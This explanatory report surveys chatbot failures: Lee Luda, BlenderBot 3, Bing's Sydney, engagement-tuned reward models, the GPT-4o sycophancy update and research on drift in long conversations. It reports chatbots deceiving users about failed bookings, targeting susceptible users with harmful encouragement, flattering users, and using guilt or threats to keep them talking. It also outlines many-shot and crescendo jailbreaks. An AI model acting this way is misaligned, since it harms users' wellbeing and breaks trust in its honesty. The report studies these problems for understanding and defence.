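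On 12 June 2025 the Seoul Eastern District Court ruled in favour of the users, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*. The court rejected Scatter Lab's arguments that it had disguised the data well enough and that training a chatbot counted as scientific research, which would have needed no consent. The awards ranged from 100,000 to 400,000 won a person, so even the smallest was several hundred times the regulator's penalty per user. Scatter Lab had appealed by mid-July, according to Lee (2025), *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*.

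### BlenderBot 3: an experiment with the trolls in mind

Meta released BlenderBot 3 to American adults on 5 August 2022 as a public research experiment. It was a large language model that could search the internet and keep a long-term memory of each user. The researchers wanted to learn from ordinary people rather than paid testers, but they knew this was risky. Their paper, *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022), gave Tay as its example of what hostile users can do.

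Several parts of the design addressed that danger. The model did not change while people were talking to it, because Meta planned to retrain it later in large batches. A classifier and a list of keywords checked both the user's message and the planned reply, and if either looked unsafe, BlenderBot changed the subject. Users could also mark replies with a thumbs up or down and give a reason.

Meta also studied how to keep trolls out of the training data. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, trained a small model to tell safe messages from unsafe ones, using labels from simulated users. When all users labelled honestly, the model's error rate was 4%. When half the users were trolls who reversed 80% of their labels, it rose to 31%. The best method compared each user's labels with the model's predictions, discarded users whose labels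 differed too often, and then removed any other suspicious messages. This cut the error rate to 12%, close to the 8% that perfectly removing the trolls' data would have achieved.

The method worked less well against the trolls who most resemble Tay's attackers. These "gaslight trolls" sent only offensive messages and labelled them all safe. Ordinary training then gave an error of 21%, and the method that had done best before raised it to 28%. However, Ju and colleagues found that judging users by their whole record helped detect trolls in a small sample of real BlenderBot conversations.

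*Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* (Hearing, 2022) reported that within days, despite these precautions, BlenderBot was repeating antisemitic stereotypes and questioning whether Joe Biden had won the 2020 election. Fortune (2022) compared it with Tay, but the cause must have been different. The model was not yet learning from the public, so one user's abuse could not reach another through it. The replies therefore came from its earlier training, which included plenty of material from the internet, or from its web searches or the conversation in progress.

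Meta kept the experiment running. On 8 August Joelle Pineau, who managed its fundamental AI research, wrote in Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022) that the offensive replies were painful to see but public tests were necessary. She reported that the chatbot had held 70,000 conversations by then and that users had flagged 0.11% of its replies as inappropriate.

That figure greatly understated the problem. For *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023), paid workers later judged a sample of the replies from the first three and a half months. They rated 1.1% inappropriate, about ten times the rate at which users had flagged replies. User flags were also unreliable, since the workers judged 46% of the replies flagged as inappropriate to be good.

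Xu and colleagues classed roughly 30% of participants as adversarial or abusive. BlenderBot's replies to these participants were inappropriate 2.4% of the time, compared with 0.6% in ordinary conversations. A typical adversarial conversation had about 13 replies, so BlenderBot would have given about one inappropriate reply for every three such conversations. Ordinary users would have met one in about every 14 conversations.

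The researchers used the results to train a successor, BlenderBot 3x. Human judges rated 94.4% of its replies as good, up from 85.3%, and it gave safer replies in difficult conversations. But BlenderBot's conversations averaged only 22.9 messages, or about 11 turns, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens after an hour or two.

### Bing Chat: two hours with a reporter

Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023, using a language model from OpenAI. The company first offered the chatbot to a limited group of testers and described its AI systems as "responsible by design" in its launch post (Microsoft, 2023).

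A week later Kevin Roose, a technology columnist for the New York Times, talked to Bing for more than two hours. The transcript in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023) begins with ordinary questions, and Bing politely refused to reveal its instructions. In the fifteenth message, Roose brought up Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of the mind that people hide. Bing answered that it was "just a chat mode" but might have a shadow self. Roose then asked it to be "as unfiltered as possible", and it replied that it wanted to be free, powerful and alive.

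About an hour into the conversation, Bing said that its real name was Sydney and that it was in love with Roose. It insisted that Roose was unhappily married. When Roose changed the subject by asking for help buying a rake, it gave sensible advice and then declared its love again. A safety filter had deleted an earlier message about engineering a virus and stealing nuclear codes, but nothing stopped the declarations of love.

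Other testers had hostile exchanges with Bing. It compared a reporter from the Associated Press to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, according to WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’*. Engadget's *Microsoft limits Bing conversations to prevent disturbing chatbot responses* reports that when a user asked about showings of a new *Avatar* film, Bing insisted that the year was still 2022 and told the user, "You have not been a good user."

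Within days, Microsoft published an explanation in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of testing. It said that sessions of 15 or more questions could make Bing repetitive, or lead it to give unhelpful replies in a tone that Microsoft had not intended. According to the company, this happened because long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes mirrored the tone of the user's messages. Microsoft added that it had not fully envisioned people using Bing for "social entertainment".

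Both causes fit Roose's conversation, but one transcript is not enough to separate their effects. Bing's first dark reply came at turn 16, just past Microsoft's threshold, but that was also the turn when Roose first asked for an unfiltered answer. Roose acknowledged pushing the chatbot out of its comfort zone. The declaration of love is better evidence for drift, since Roose did not ask for it and Bing kept returning to it after he changed the subject. To find out how much length mattered, a tester would have to ask the same question at turn 1 and at turn 16, and repeat the test many times.

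### The turn caps

On 17 February Microsoft limited users to 5 turns a session and 50 a day, and cleared the context after each session. In another post in its *The new Bing & Edge* series, the company said that most people found their answers within 5 turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The share at risk, those that reached 15 questions, must have been at least that large and was probably larger, because a conversation with 50 messages has at least 25 turns.

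Under the new cap, Roose's session would have ended ten turns before the question about the shadow self. The cap dealt with both possible causes, because it left no time for the model to get confused or for a user to lead it far from its usual tone. Unlike XiaoIce's 30-minute timeout, which was meant to give the user a rest, Bing's cap was meant to control the chatbot's behaviour.

Users complained, and Microsoft started relaxing the caps four days later.

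| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 |
| Early March | 8 | 120 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| Later in March | 15 | 150 |
| End of March | 20 | 200 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back* covered the first increase in Bing Chat's turn limit, and Digital Trends and Neowin covered the next few. gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day* reported the rise from 15 to 20 turns, and Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat’s session limit* (2023) helps to date it. Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* reported the last increase.

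Within six weeks, users could again hold conversations of the length that Microsoft had called risky. In the meantime, the company had added a counter of remaining turns and let users choose between precise, balanced and creative styles. Yusuf Mehdi, the executive who announced the limit of 10, cited "steady progress with quality of experience". That may well have been true, but it is much weaker evidence than the rate of bad replies at each conversation length would have been.

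### Which lessons reached later chatbots

The clearest case of one company's failure informing another's later design is Meta's response to Microsoft's Tay. Meta's researchers cited Tay, delayed their chatbot's learning until they could filter the data, and tested defences against trolls, but these careful precautions did not prevent another embarrassing launch.

Tay's influence on Bing is harder to establish. Microsoft may have had Tay in mind when it limited the release and added the filter that deleted Roose's most alarming reply, but its launch post credits a long-running programme on responsible AI in general. Precautions against trolls would have done little for Roose anyway, because he was curious and mostly polite, and a filter for abusive language would probably not block "I'm in love with you".

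Some of Bing's testers were also trying to provoke it, so the contrast between hostile users in Tay's case and long conversations in Bing's is useful but a little too neat. A more important difference is that Tay's makers feared what many users could teach a shared system, while Bing's problems built up within a single conversation, and clearing the context was enough to start afresh.

Microsoft's experience with XiaoIce was a much better warning about long conversations. When Microsoft first relaxed the caps on Bing, it wrote that long and intricate sessions were "not something we would typically find with internal testing". But five years earlier, its researchers had reported XiaoIce chats that lasted about a day and trouble keeping its personality consistent in long ones. The Bing team could have known that people would chat for hours and that a persona might not stay consistent.

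This looks like a forecast of Sydney only in hindsight. XiaoIce's inconsistency came largely from piecing together stored replies, and its makers did not predict that a chatbot would turn hostile or refuse to drop a declaration of love. Microsoft did not mention XiaoIce in its first two posts about Bing's long sessions, so there is no sign that the older findings shaped the caps. Kevin Scott, the company's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". That is too strong, because a few testers could have held the same conversation in an evening before the launch.

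Lee Luda had its clearest influence on regulators. The case confirmed that South Korean privacy law covers the data used to train AI, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In January 2025 the same regulator went further and ordered the destruction of a model trained on unlawfully obtained data. BlenderBot's users, unlike the people whose chats were used for Lee Luda, agreed to let researchers use their chats and could opt out. Shuster and colleagues explained these terms as a way to share data for reproducible research, so they may not have been a response to Lee Luda. Private chats were still a concern in 2026, when the bankruptcy of Character.AI raised fears about what would happen to its users' records, according to EPIC's *Seoul Economic Daily* item.

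## What happens when chatbots are tuned to keep people talking

XiaoIce learned partly from replies that people had labelled by hand. A company can instead take labels from users' behaviour, which is cheaper and yields millions of them. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes such a system at Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters.

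### From a user's behaviour to a different reply

Chai's procedure has four steps:

1. The app records what the user does after each reply, such as writing back, pressing a button to get a different answer, or giving a star rating.
2. Software turns this into a label y, either 1 or 0, for each reply. To reward length, it gives a 0 to the last one or two replies before the user left and a 1 to all the earlier ones.
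3. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the label from the reply r and the conversation so far, C: R(r) = P(y = 1 | r, C).
4. For each new message the chatbot writes several possible replies, usually four, and the app sends the one with the highest score.

Chai did not use the reward model's scores to retrain the chatbot itself, as reinforcement learning would. Either way, a chatbot can become clingy without anyone instructing it to, because the reward model will score clingy replies higher if users tend to send more messages after them.

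Tuning a chatbot to keep people talking can hurt users. Suppose a woman writes after midnight that she has quarrelled with her sister and can't stop thinking about it. The chatbot could suggest that she sleep and ring her sister in the morning, or it could ask what else her sister has done over the years. If the chance that she writes again after each reply is a constant p, the expected number of further messages is p + p² + p³ + … = p / (1 − p).

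| Reply | p | Expected further messages | Her rating of the chat next day, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests sleep | 0.5 | 1 | 8 |
| Asks for more grievances | 0.9 | 9 | 4 |

A reward model trained on conversation length gives a higher score to the question about grievances, because its data doesn't include the next day's rating. Suppose the chatbot would write that kind of reply one time in five. If it generated four candidates and sent the one with the highest score, the user would get such a reply 59% of the time, which is the chance that at least one of the four asks about grievances (1 − 0.8⁴). With 16 candidates, it would be 97%.

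The company could add her rating to the reward, with each rating point counting for w messages. Suggesting sleep would then earn 1 + 8w and asking about grievances would earn 9 + 4w, so the reward would favor suggesting sleep only if w is more than 2. A different user might have needed to talk, and then the longer chat would also have been the better one.

### Chai's live tests

Chai tested its method on real users. The chatbot was GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. The company had trained it further on novels because training on ordinary dialogue made it bland. Chai randomly assigned some users to this chatbot alone and others to the same chatbot with a reward model about a fiftieth of its size. It compared the average number of user messages per session, which is essentially XiaoIce's CPS, over at least 12 hours.

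A reward model trained on 12 million labelled replies to predict whether the user would continue made conversations 51% longer. One that predicted whether the user would ask for a different answer made them 21% longer. More training data and more candidate replies both increased the effect.

In a longer test, Chai gave new users one of three reward models or none and followed them for 30 days. The table shows changes relative to the group with no reward model.

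| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Requests for a different answer | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different answer | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The reward that lengthened chats the most produced the smallest gain in retention. Avoiding replies that annoyed people barely lengthened their chats but brought back about twice as many extra users as that reward did. The retention figures have margins of about 4.5 percentage points, so the last two rows are too close to rank with confidence. They are also relative changes, so if 10 in 100 users would have been active on day 30 anyway, a 30% increase makes 13.

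These tests are strong evidence that a company can change how long people talk by changing how its chatbot chooses replies, because users were randomly assigned to versions. They provide no evidence about whether users were better off. The most direct measure of users' opinions was star ratings, and 84% of those were already the maximum. The paper is also unfinished, with an "X" in place of some of the smaller results.

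### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

Rewarding a chatbot for users' approval can distort its behaviour in much the same way as rewarding it for longer conversations. This happened with GPT-4o, a model OpenAI has since retired from ChatGPT. By OpenAI's own account, an update it released on 24 and 25 April 2025 made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively.

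According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company combines several reward signals in reinforcement learning, and for this update it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, including some to memory and the use of fresher data, had together weakened the main reward signal that kept sycophancy in check.

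OpenAI's tests before the launch mostly looked good. Its standard evaluations did not measure sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive user response, and later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was a poor check for sycophancy because people's preference for agreement, which can make a model sycophantic in training, can also make that model look like an improvement in testing. The few experts who disliked the tone were a more independent source of evidence.

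By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had noticed a problem with the model. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials looked good.

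OpenAI's account is unusually frank for a company, but it does not fully establish the cause. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and did not report the effect of removing only the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal. The episode shows that a popular update can be harmful, and user ratings likely contributed.

### When only a few users reward harmful replies

Many ChatGPT users noticed the April update, but training on feedback could also produce harm that most users never see. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed this with simulated users. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. In repeated rounds, the researchers trained the chatbot to write more replies like those rated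 well and fewer like those rated badly.

Within a few rounds, the chatbot had learned to exploit users' ratings. When a booking tool failed, it told users their booking had succeeded. It encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence when they gave good ratings for encouragement.

The researchers then made only some of the simulated therapy users susceptible in this way, and the others rewarded sensible advice. Even when just 2% were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

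Training on user approval can favour a chatbot that harms only susceptible users. Suppose that 2% of users are susceptible and approve only of harmful replies, while everyone else approves only of good ones. A chatbot that behaves well with everyone gets 98% approval, one that harms everyone gets 2%, and one that adapts to each user gets 100%. On a company's dashboard, the adaptive chatbot would score two percentage points higher than the well-behaved one. A tester who sampled 50 users at random would have a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of finding no susceptible ones.

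Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not distinguish the model trained with 2% susceptible users from the original. Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the problem by mixing in safety data, up to three quarters of the total. This improved scores on standard tests but had little effect on the harmful therapy replies. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some cases. In the booking task, it stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of their trips instead.

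The experiment shows that this kind of targeting is possible, but we don't know whether any commercial companion does it. The researchers chose which users would reward harm, and the conversations lasted only one or two turns. They tried training over as many as ten steps, but the training was too unstable to increase the harmful behaviour much. A 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, which Williams and colleagues cite, provides some supporting evidence from real people. It found that training on human ratings could teach models to mislead the raters about factual and coding questions.

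### The cost of a warm manner

A companion chatbot usually has to sound kind, whether or not its makers tune it for longer conversations or higher ratings. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether training a model to sound warmer affects its accuracy. They took 1,617 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in a warmer style without changing their content. They trained five models on the rewritten conversations, then asked the models questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

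The warm models' error rates were on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models', a relative increase of about 60%. This is below the range of 10 to 30 points in the paper's abstract. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness, and was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief along with the question. For example, a warm model was more likely to agree with a sad user who thought the Earth was flat.

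To check whether any retraining would have done the same damage, the researchers trained three of the models on a blunt, unemotional version of the same replies. These models stayed about as accurate as the originals or improved. Instructing a model to be warm had a smaller and less consistent effect than training it to be warm. Most of the warm models did as well as before on ordinary tests of knowledge, mathematics and refusing harmful requests, so a company that ran only those tests could miss the problem.

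The questions were single messages with checkable answers, unlike months of talk about a marriage. But sadness and mistaken beliefs, which widened the gap, are common in conversations with companion chatbots. The paper suggests training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies by skilled therapists, but does not test this.

### Replies to users who say goodbye

The end of a conversation is a good place to look for engagement tactics because the user has said they want to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of real conversations, 11% to 23% included a farewell, and longer conversations were more likely to include one.

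The researchers then audited six apps. They had GPT-4o play the user, chat for four turns and say it was leaving. They collected 200 replies from each app and judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative, for example because it made the user feel guilty or ignored the goodbye.

| App | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
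| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37% excludes Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. Including Flourish lowers the figure to 31%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Some people would call "You're leaving already?" ordinary politeness, so the total depends on whether such remarks are counted. However, two coders applied the categories very consistently.

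The results in the table may not come from engagement optimisation. Chai, which had published its method for making chats longer, had the lowest share of the five commercial apps, though its system may have changed since 2023. On several of the apps, the replies also depended on which characters the researchers picked, and a possessive character might refuse to let someone go because its creator wrote it that way. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the tactics came from training, developers' instructions or something else.

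To test whether such replies work, researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye. Each person got a randomly assigned reply and could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people imagined getting one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further time (seconds) | Further messages | Negative reactions among people who wrote again | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
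|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.23 | – | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.60 | 4% | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going" | 63 | 1.59 | 33% | 74 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 11% | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 0.98 | 6% | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 42 | 0.93 | 21% | 70 |

Every manipulative reply kept people longer than the neutral one. The teaser about "one more thing" led people to send about 16 times as many messages as the neutral reply did, mostly because so few people wrote again after a neutral goodbye. It kept them for less than a minute and a half longer. In three quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the person said again that they were leaving.

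Anger helped explain why people wrote more after manipulative replies, but not why they stayed longer. Some wrote back only to object, for example by asking "Are you threatening me?" Curiosity explained much of the teaser's effect, while enjoyment and guilt explained none of it. These explanations are less certain than the effects, because the researchers randomised the replies but not the feelings. The participants were also finishing a paid task, so leaving the chat meant something different from leaving it to go to bed or meet a friend.

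Another experiment with 1,160 people found that the teaser worked equally well after 5 and 15 minutes of chat. This suggests that curiosity can keep people talking without much prior attachment, though guilt could still work better on someone who has talked to the same companion for a year. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) links prolonged use to guilt, attachment and features such as limitless topics.

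The threatening and needy replies made people much more inclined to abandon the app, so a company that used them might lose customers. The teaser did not have this effect. In an interview for Karpas (2026), *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, De Freitas said that people are not very good at detecting this kind of manipulation. That is a little too strong, because participants did rate the teaser as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, though they didn't seem to mind enough to leave. *AI Watchdog* (2026) likewise cites research in which users recognised manipulative designs but still reported being influenced by them.

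Later studies using other methods have found similar behaviour. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions when they were between 18 and 25, and 13 of them also shared parts of their chats. Companions coaxed them to keep talking and claimed to need their care. One threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship. The researchers recruited participants online, partly by approaching people who had posted about their experiences, so the study cannot show how common this behaviour is.

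Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, examined the screens around the chat in five popular companion apps. All five had dark patterns, which are designs that benefit a company at the user's expense. In HiWaifu, a pop-up suggested similar characters every time the user closed a chat. An app can therefore discourage people from leaving even if its chatbot says goodbye politely.

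### Telling value from compulsion

Companies can reasonably reply that people may talk to a chatbot for longer because they enjoy it or because it helps them. Irvine and colleagues argue that people who find a chatbot's replies captivating will have longer conversations and come back more often, so both measures reflect enjoyment. De Freitas and colleagues, who criticise the goodbye tactics, had found in earlier research that AI companions can reduce loneliness.

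Someone who wanted to stop after ten minutes and couldn't would look the same in the data as someone who was enjoying the chat. Return visits are only slightly better evidence of enjoyment, because people go back to habits they regret. The goodbye experiments come closer to separating enjoyment from compulsion, although staying another minute out of curiosity is far from compulsive. The teaser kept people in the chat without making them expect to enjoy continuing any more. After 15 minutes of chat, people who got the teaser rated their expected enjoyment at 57 out of 100, compared with 58 for those who got a neutral goodbye.

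Asking people the next day whether they were glad they had stayed would give better evidence. An app could also let users choose a stopping time in advance, then record how often they overran it and whether they regretted it. Regularly breaking limits they still wanted to keep would suggest a loss of control.

The most useful test would randomly assign users to a chatbot tuned for longer conversations or to one tuned for how satisfied users were a week later. Researchers would then compare the two groups' app use, sleep, loneliness and time with other people. If the first group talked more but was no better off, the extra conversation was probably worth little to them. Researchers would need to report results for the heaviest and most vulnerable users separately, since harm to 2% of people can go unnoticed in an average.

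In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used about 47,000 turns of conversation to estimate how GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika tend to respond to vulnerable users. They point out that outsiders cannot tell from transcripts what a company trained its chatbot to achieve, and that companies rarely disclose it.

Karpas reports that most American bills on chatbot safety mainly call for transparency or regular reminders that the user is talking to a machine. Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Karpas that almost all users already know this. Participants in the goodbye experiments had been told that they would be chatting with an AI, and the teaser still kept them talking.

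## How replies change as a conversation grows longer

Training shapes a chatbot's habits, but its replies can also change during a conversation while the model stays the same. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones. For example, the chatbot might suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions wanting to die, but give an answer that breaks its rules after many more messages. OpenAI said that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as messages accumulate, but this leaves the cause largely unexplained. Microsoft had given a similar warning about Bing sessions of 15 or more questions.

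Researchers have proposed four more specific causes: the model imitates earlier turns, its instructions influence its replies less, it mirrors the user's tone, and stored memories carry its stance into new sessions. All four can operate at once, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

### Imitating earlier turns

Language models continue the patterns in their context. Given a few English words with their French translations, a model will translate the next word into French without any retraining. Researchers call this in-context learning. A conversation also works as a set of examples, so a chatbot that has called someone a genius in each of its last 20 replies is more likely to do so in the next one.

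The clearest evidence comes from deliberate attacks. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) describes "many-shot jailbreaking", in which an attacker fills the context with examples of a chatbot misbehaving. As the number of examples grows, the model becomes more likely to misbehave in the same way, and this increase follows a predictable curve. In a "crescendo" attack, the user starts with harmless requests and builds on the chatbot's replies until it says something it would have refused to say at the start. People developing a delusion are not trying to defeat safeguards, but the researchers think they may trigger the same mechanism by accident.

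Imitation of its own earlier replies cannot fully explain a chatbot's drift. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) estimated the effect of a longer context separately from the effect of how often the chatbot had already behaved in a certain way. Another 100 messages still raised the share of relational replies, such as declarations of romantic feeling, by about 6 percentage points and the share of delusional replies by about 4 points.

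### Instructions that lose weight

As a model writes, a mechanism called attention determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. It gives the tokens weights that add up to 1, so more weight for some leaves less for the others. If all tokens had equal weight, 300 tokens of company instructions would get half of the total in a 600-token context but only 1% in a 30,000-token context. Real models learn to give some tokens far more weight than others, so these figures only illustrate how the instructions' share can shrink.

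*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study by Li and colleagues in which models drifted from an assigned persona within a few turns. That study attributed the drift to the models' declining attention to the instructions at the start. If so, a rule such as "encourage the user to see friends" will probably lose its effect over a conversation when a companion app puts it only at the top of the context. Repeating the rule before each reply might help, though it would take up some of the context.

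### Mirroring the user

People usually match the tone of the message they are answering, and models learn this from human text. Microsoft blamed some of Bing's strange replies on this tendency. It can happen even in reply to a first message. When Nicholls and colleagues opened a conversation with Grok 4.1 Fast using the kind of loose, incoherent message that can be a symptom of psychosis, it replied in the same style. When a message described an evil being in the mirror, it replied like a character in a horror story and told the user to drive an iron nail through the glass.

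Lu and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, looked for this kind of change inside three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They measured activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, in three steps:

1. They had each model answer 240 questions while playing each of 275 characters, such as a reviewer, a bard or a ghost, and recorded its average activations for each character.
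2. They recorded its average activations when it answered the same questions as its normal self.
3. They subtracted the average for the characters from the average for the normal assistant.

The result is a direction in the model's activation space, called the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along it indicates how closely the model resembles its usual assistant persona at that moment.

The researchers then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four topics. The three tested models stayed close to the assistant end of the axis when helping with coding and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about whether AI is conscious. The pattern was the same with each of the three models that played users. The tested models had no special instructions, so the shift could not have been caused by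 such instructions losing their effect.

The content of the latest user message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Replies to emotional disclosures and questions about the model's inner life tended to fall far from the assistant end of the axis, while replies to practical requests tended to fall close to it. In one test, Qwen agreed to play a criminal who sold inside information, then moved back towards its usual persona as the user asked for ordinary explanations. By the end, it refused a harmful request about half the time.

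A chatbot's behaviour may drift more because of the subject of a conversation than the number of turns. A long conversation about code may barely change it, and some of the drift that seems to come from length may be a response to users becoming more personal as they go on. The effect of length is hard to separate from the effect of users' messages because those messages are partly responses to what the chatbot said before.

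When the researchers gave a model a role and then asked it a harmful question, models further from the assistant end of the axis were more likely to answer, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Models playing a demon also gave more harmful answers than models playing an angel, though the two roles were about equally far from the assistant end.

To test whether the position causes the harm, Lu and colleagues stopped the model from moving too far. If h is the model's activations at some layer, v is the Assistant Axis and τ is the lowest position allowed, they replaced h with

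h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the current position. Suppose that v has length 1 and τ is 5. At position 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. At position 2, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3v and moves the model back to 5.

This "activation capping" cut harmful answers by nearly 60% when prompts used a role to get around safeguards, without lowering scores on tests of ability. The evidence from emotional conversations is limited to a few examples. In one, a simulated user told Llama that they no longer wanted to talk to anyone else and wished to leave the world behind. The ordinary model endorsed the idea, while the capped model's reply treated the message as a sign of serious distress.

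None of the three models was a leading commercial one. Capping could also conflict with the purpose of a companion app, since users often want the chatbot to play a character, such as a pirate or a boyfriend, rather than an assistant. Qwen still played its assigned role when capped, so some compromise may be possible.

### Memory and a stance that persists

Memory could make drift last longer, but there is little direct evidence for this. According to Nicholls and colleagues, the original ChatGPT could read only about 3,000 words at a time, so it lost the start of a conversation after a few exchanges. Newer chatbots can keep far more, in the context and in stored memories. If an app saves a note that the user and the chatbot have discovered a hidden truth about reality, a new session may begin with that false belief already in the context. Clearing the context after each session, as Microsoft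 did with Bing, would not remove the note.

Chen (2026), in *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning*, measured whether replies steered users towards other people or presented the chatbot as their only support. One set of instructions made the chatbot encourage dependence, and another made it keep its distance. After several turns, Chen replaced both sets with the same general instructions and continued the two conversations with identical neutral messages. The replies in the two conversations stayed about 60 points apart on a 100-point scale.

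The stance persisted without the instructions because the conversation they had produced was still in the context. Shuffling the earlier turns made little difference. Chen then added turns that pushed the stance the other way. It returned to its previous level if those turns were deleted, but barely recovered if they stayed in the context. By contrast, a single claim lost about 80% of its influence with each turn, leaving about 4% after two turns.

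The stance levelled off after about six turns and did not become more extreme in conversations of up to 36 turns. A companion chatbot could therefore start acting as a person's only friend within a few minutes and continue in that role. This fits poorly with the idea that a chatbot's behaviour gets worse with each additional hour.

Chen tested small open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, without a memory feature. The measure also has a serious weakness, because human raters agreed well about extreme replies but hardly at all about those in between. Showing automated judges the whole conversation did not make them agree any better. The disagreement may arise because "I'm here for you" means something different to a person with many friends than to someone with none.

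Chen found another behaviour that could make a chatbot seem more like a friend. When users described a personal experience and invited the chatbot to share its own, one model invented a past for itself, including pets, a working-class childhood and a recent breakup, in about 40% of turns. A single instruction not to claim a past cut the rate from 39% to 1%. XiaoIce had similarly claimed that someone had rejected it that day. Whether these inventions increase dependence is unknown, because Chen's test was inconclusive.

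### How agreement alone can produce a false belief

A user can fall into a delusional spiral even if the chatbot's behaviour does not drift at all. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, showed how with a mathematical model. Their example is a woman who is unsure whether vaccines are safe. Each round of her conversation has four steps:

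1. She states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her beliefs. If she is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 60% of the time.
2. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence.
3. With probability π it is sycophantic and reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to make something up. Otherwise it truthfully reports one of the two pieces, chosen at random.
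4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. She assumes that the chatbot is always truthful and impartial.

Suppose that vaccines are in fact safe. Each piece of evidence has a 2/5 chance of being worrying if vaccines are safe and a 3/5 chance if they are dangerous. She starts at 50%, mentions her doubts about the flu shot, and hears from the chatbot about a severe allergic reaction. Her new belief is

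P(dangerous | worrying report) = (0.5 × 3/5) / (0.5 × 3/5 + 0.5 × 2/5) = 0.6

This is a sensible response to one report. Each further worrying report multiplies her odds that vaccines are dangerous by 1.5, and each reassuring one divides them by 1.5. Once she has heard 12 more worrying reports than reassuring ones, she is over 99% sure of the danger, which the researchers call a catastrophic spiral.

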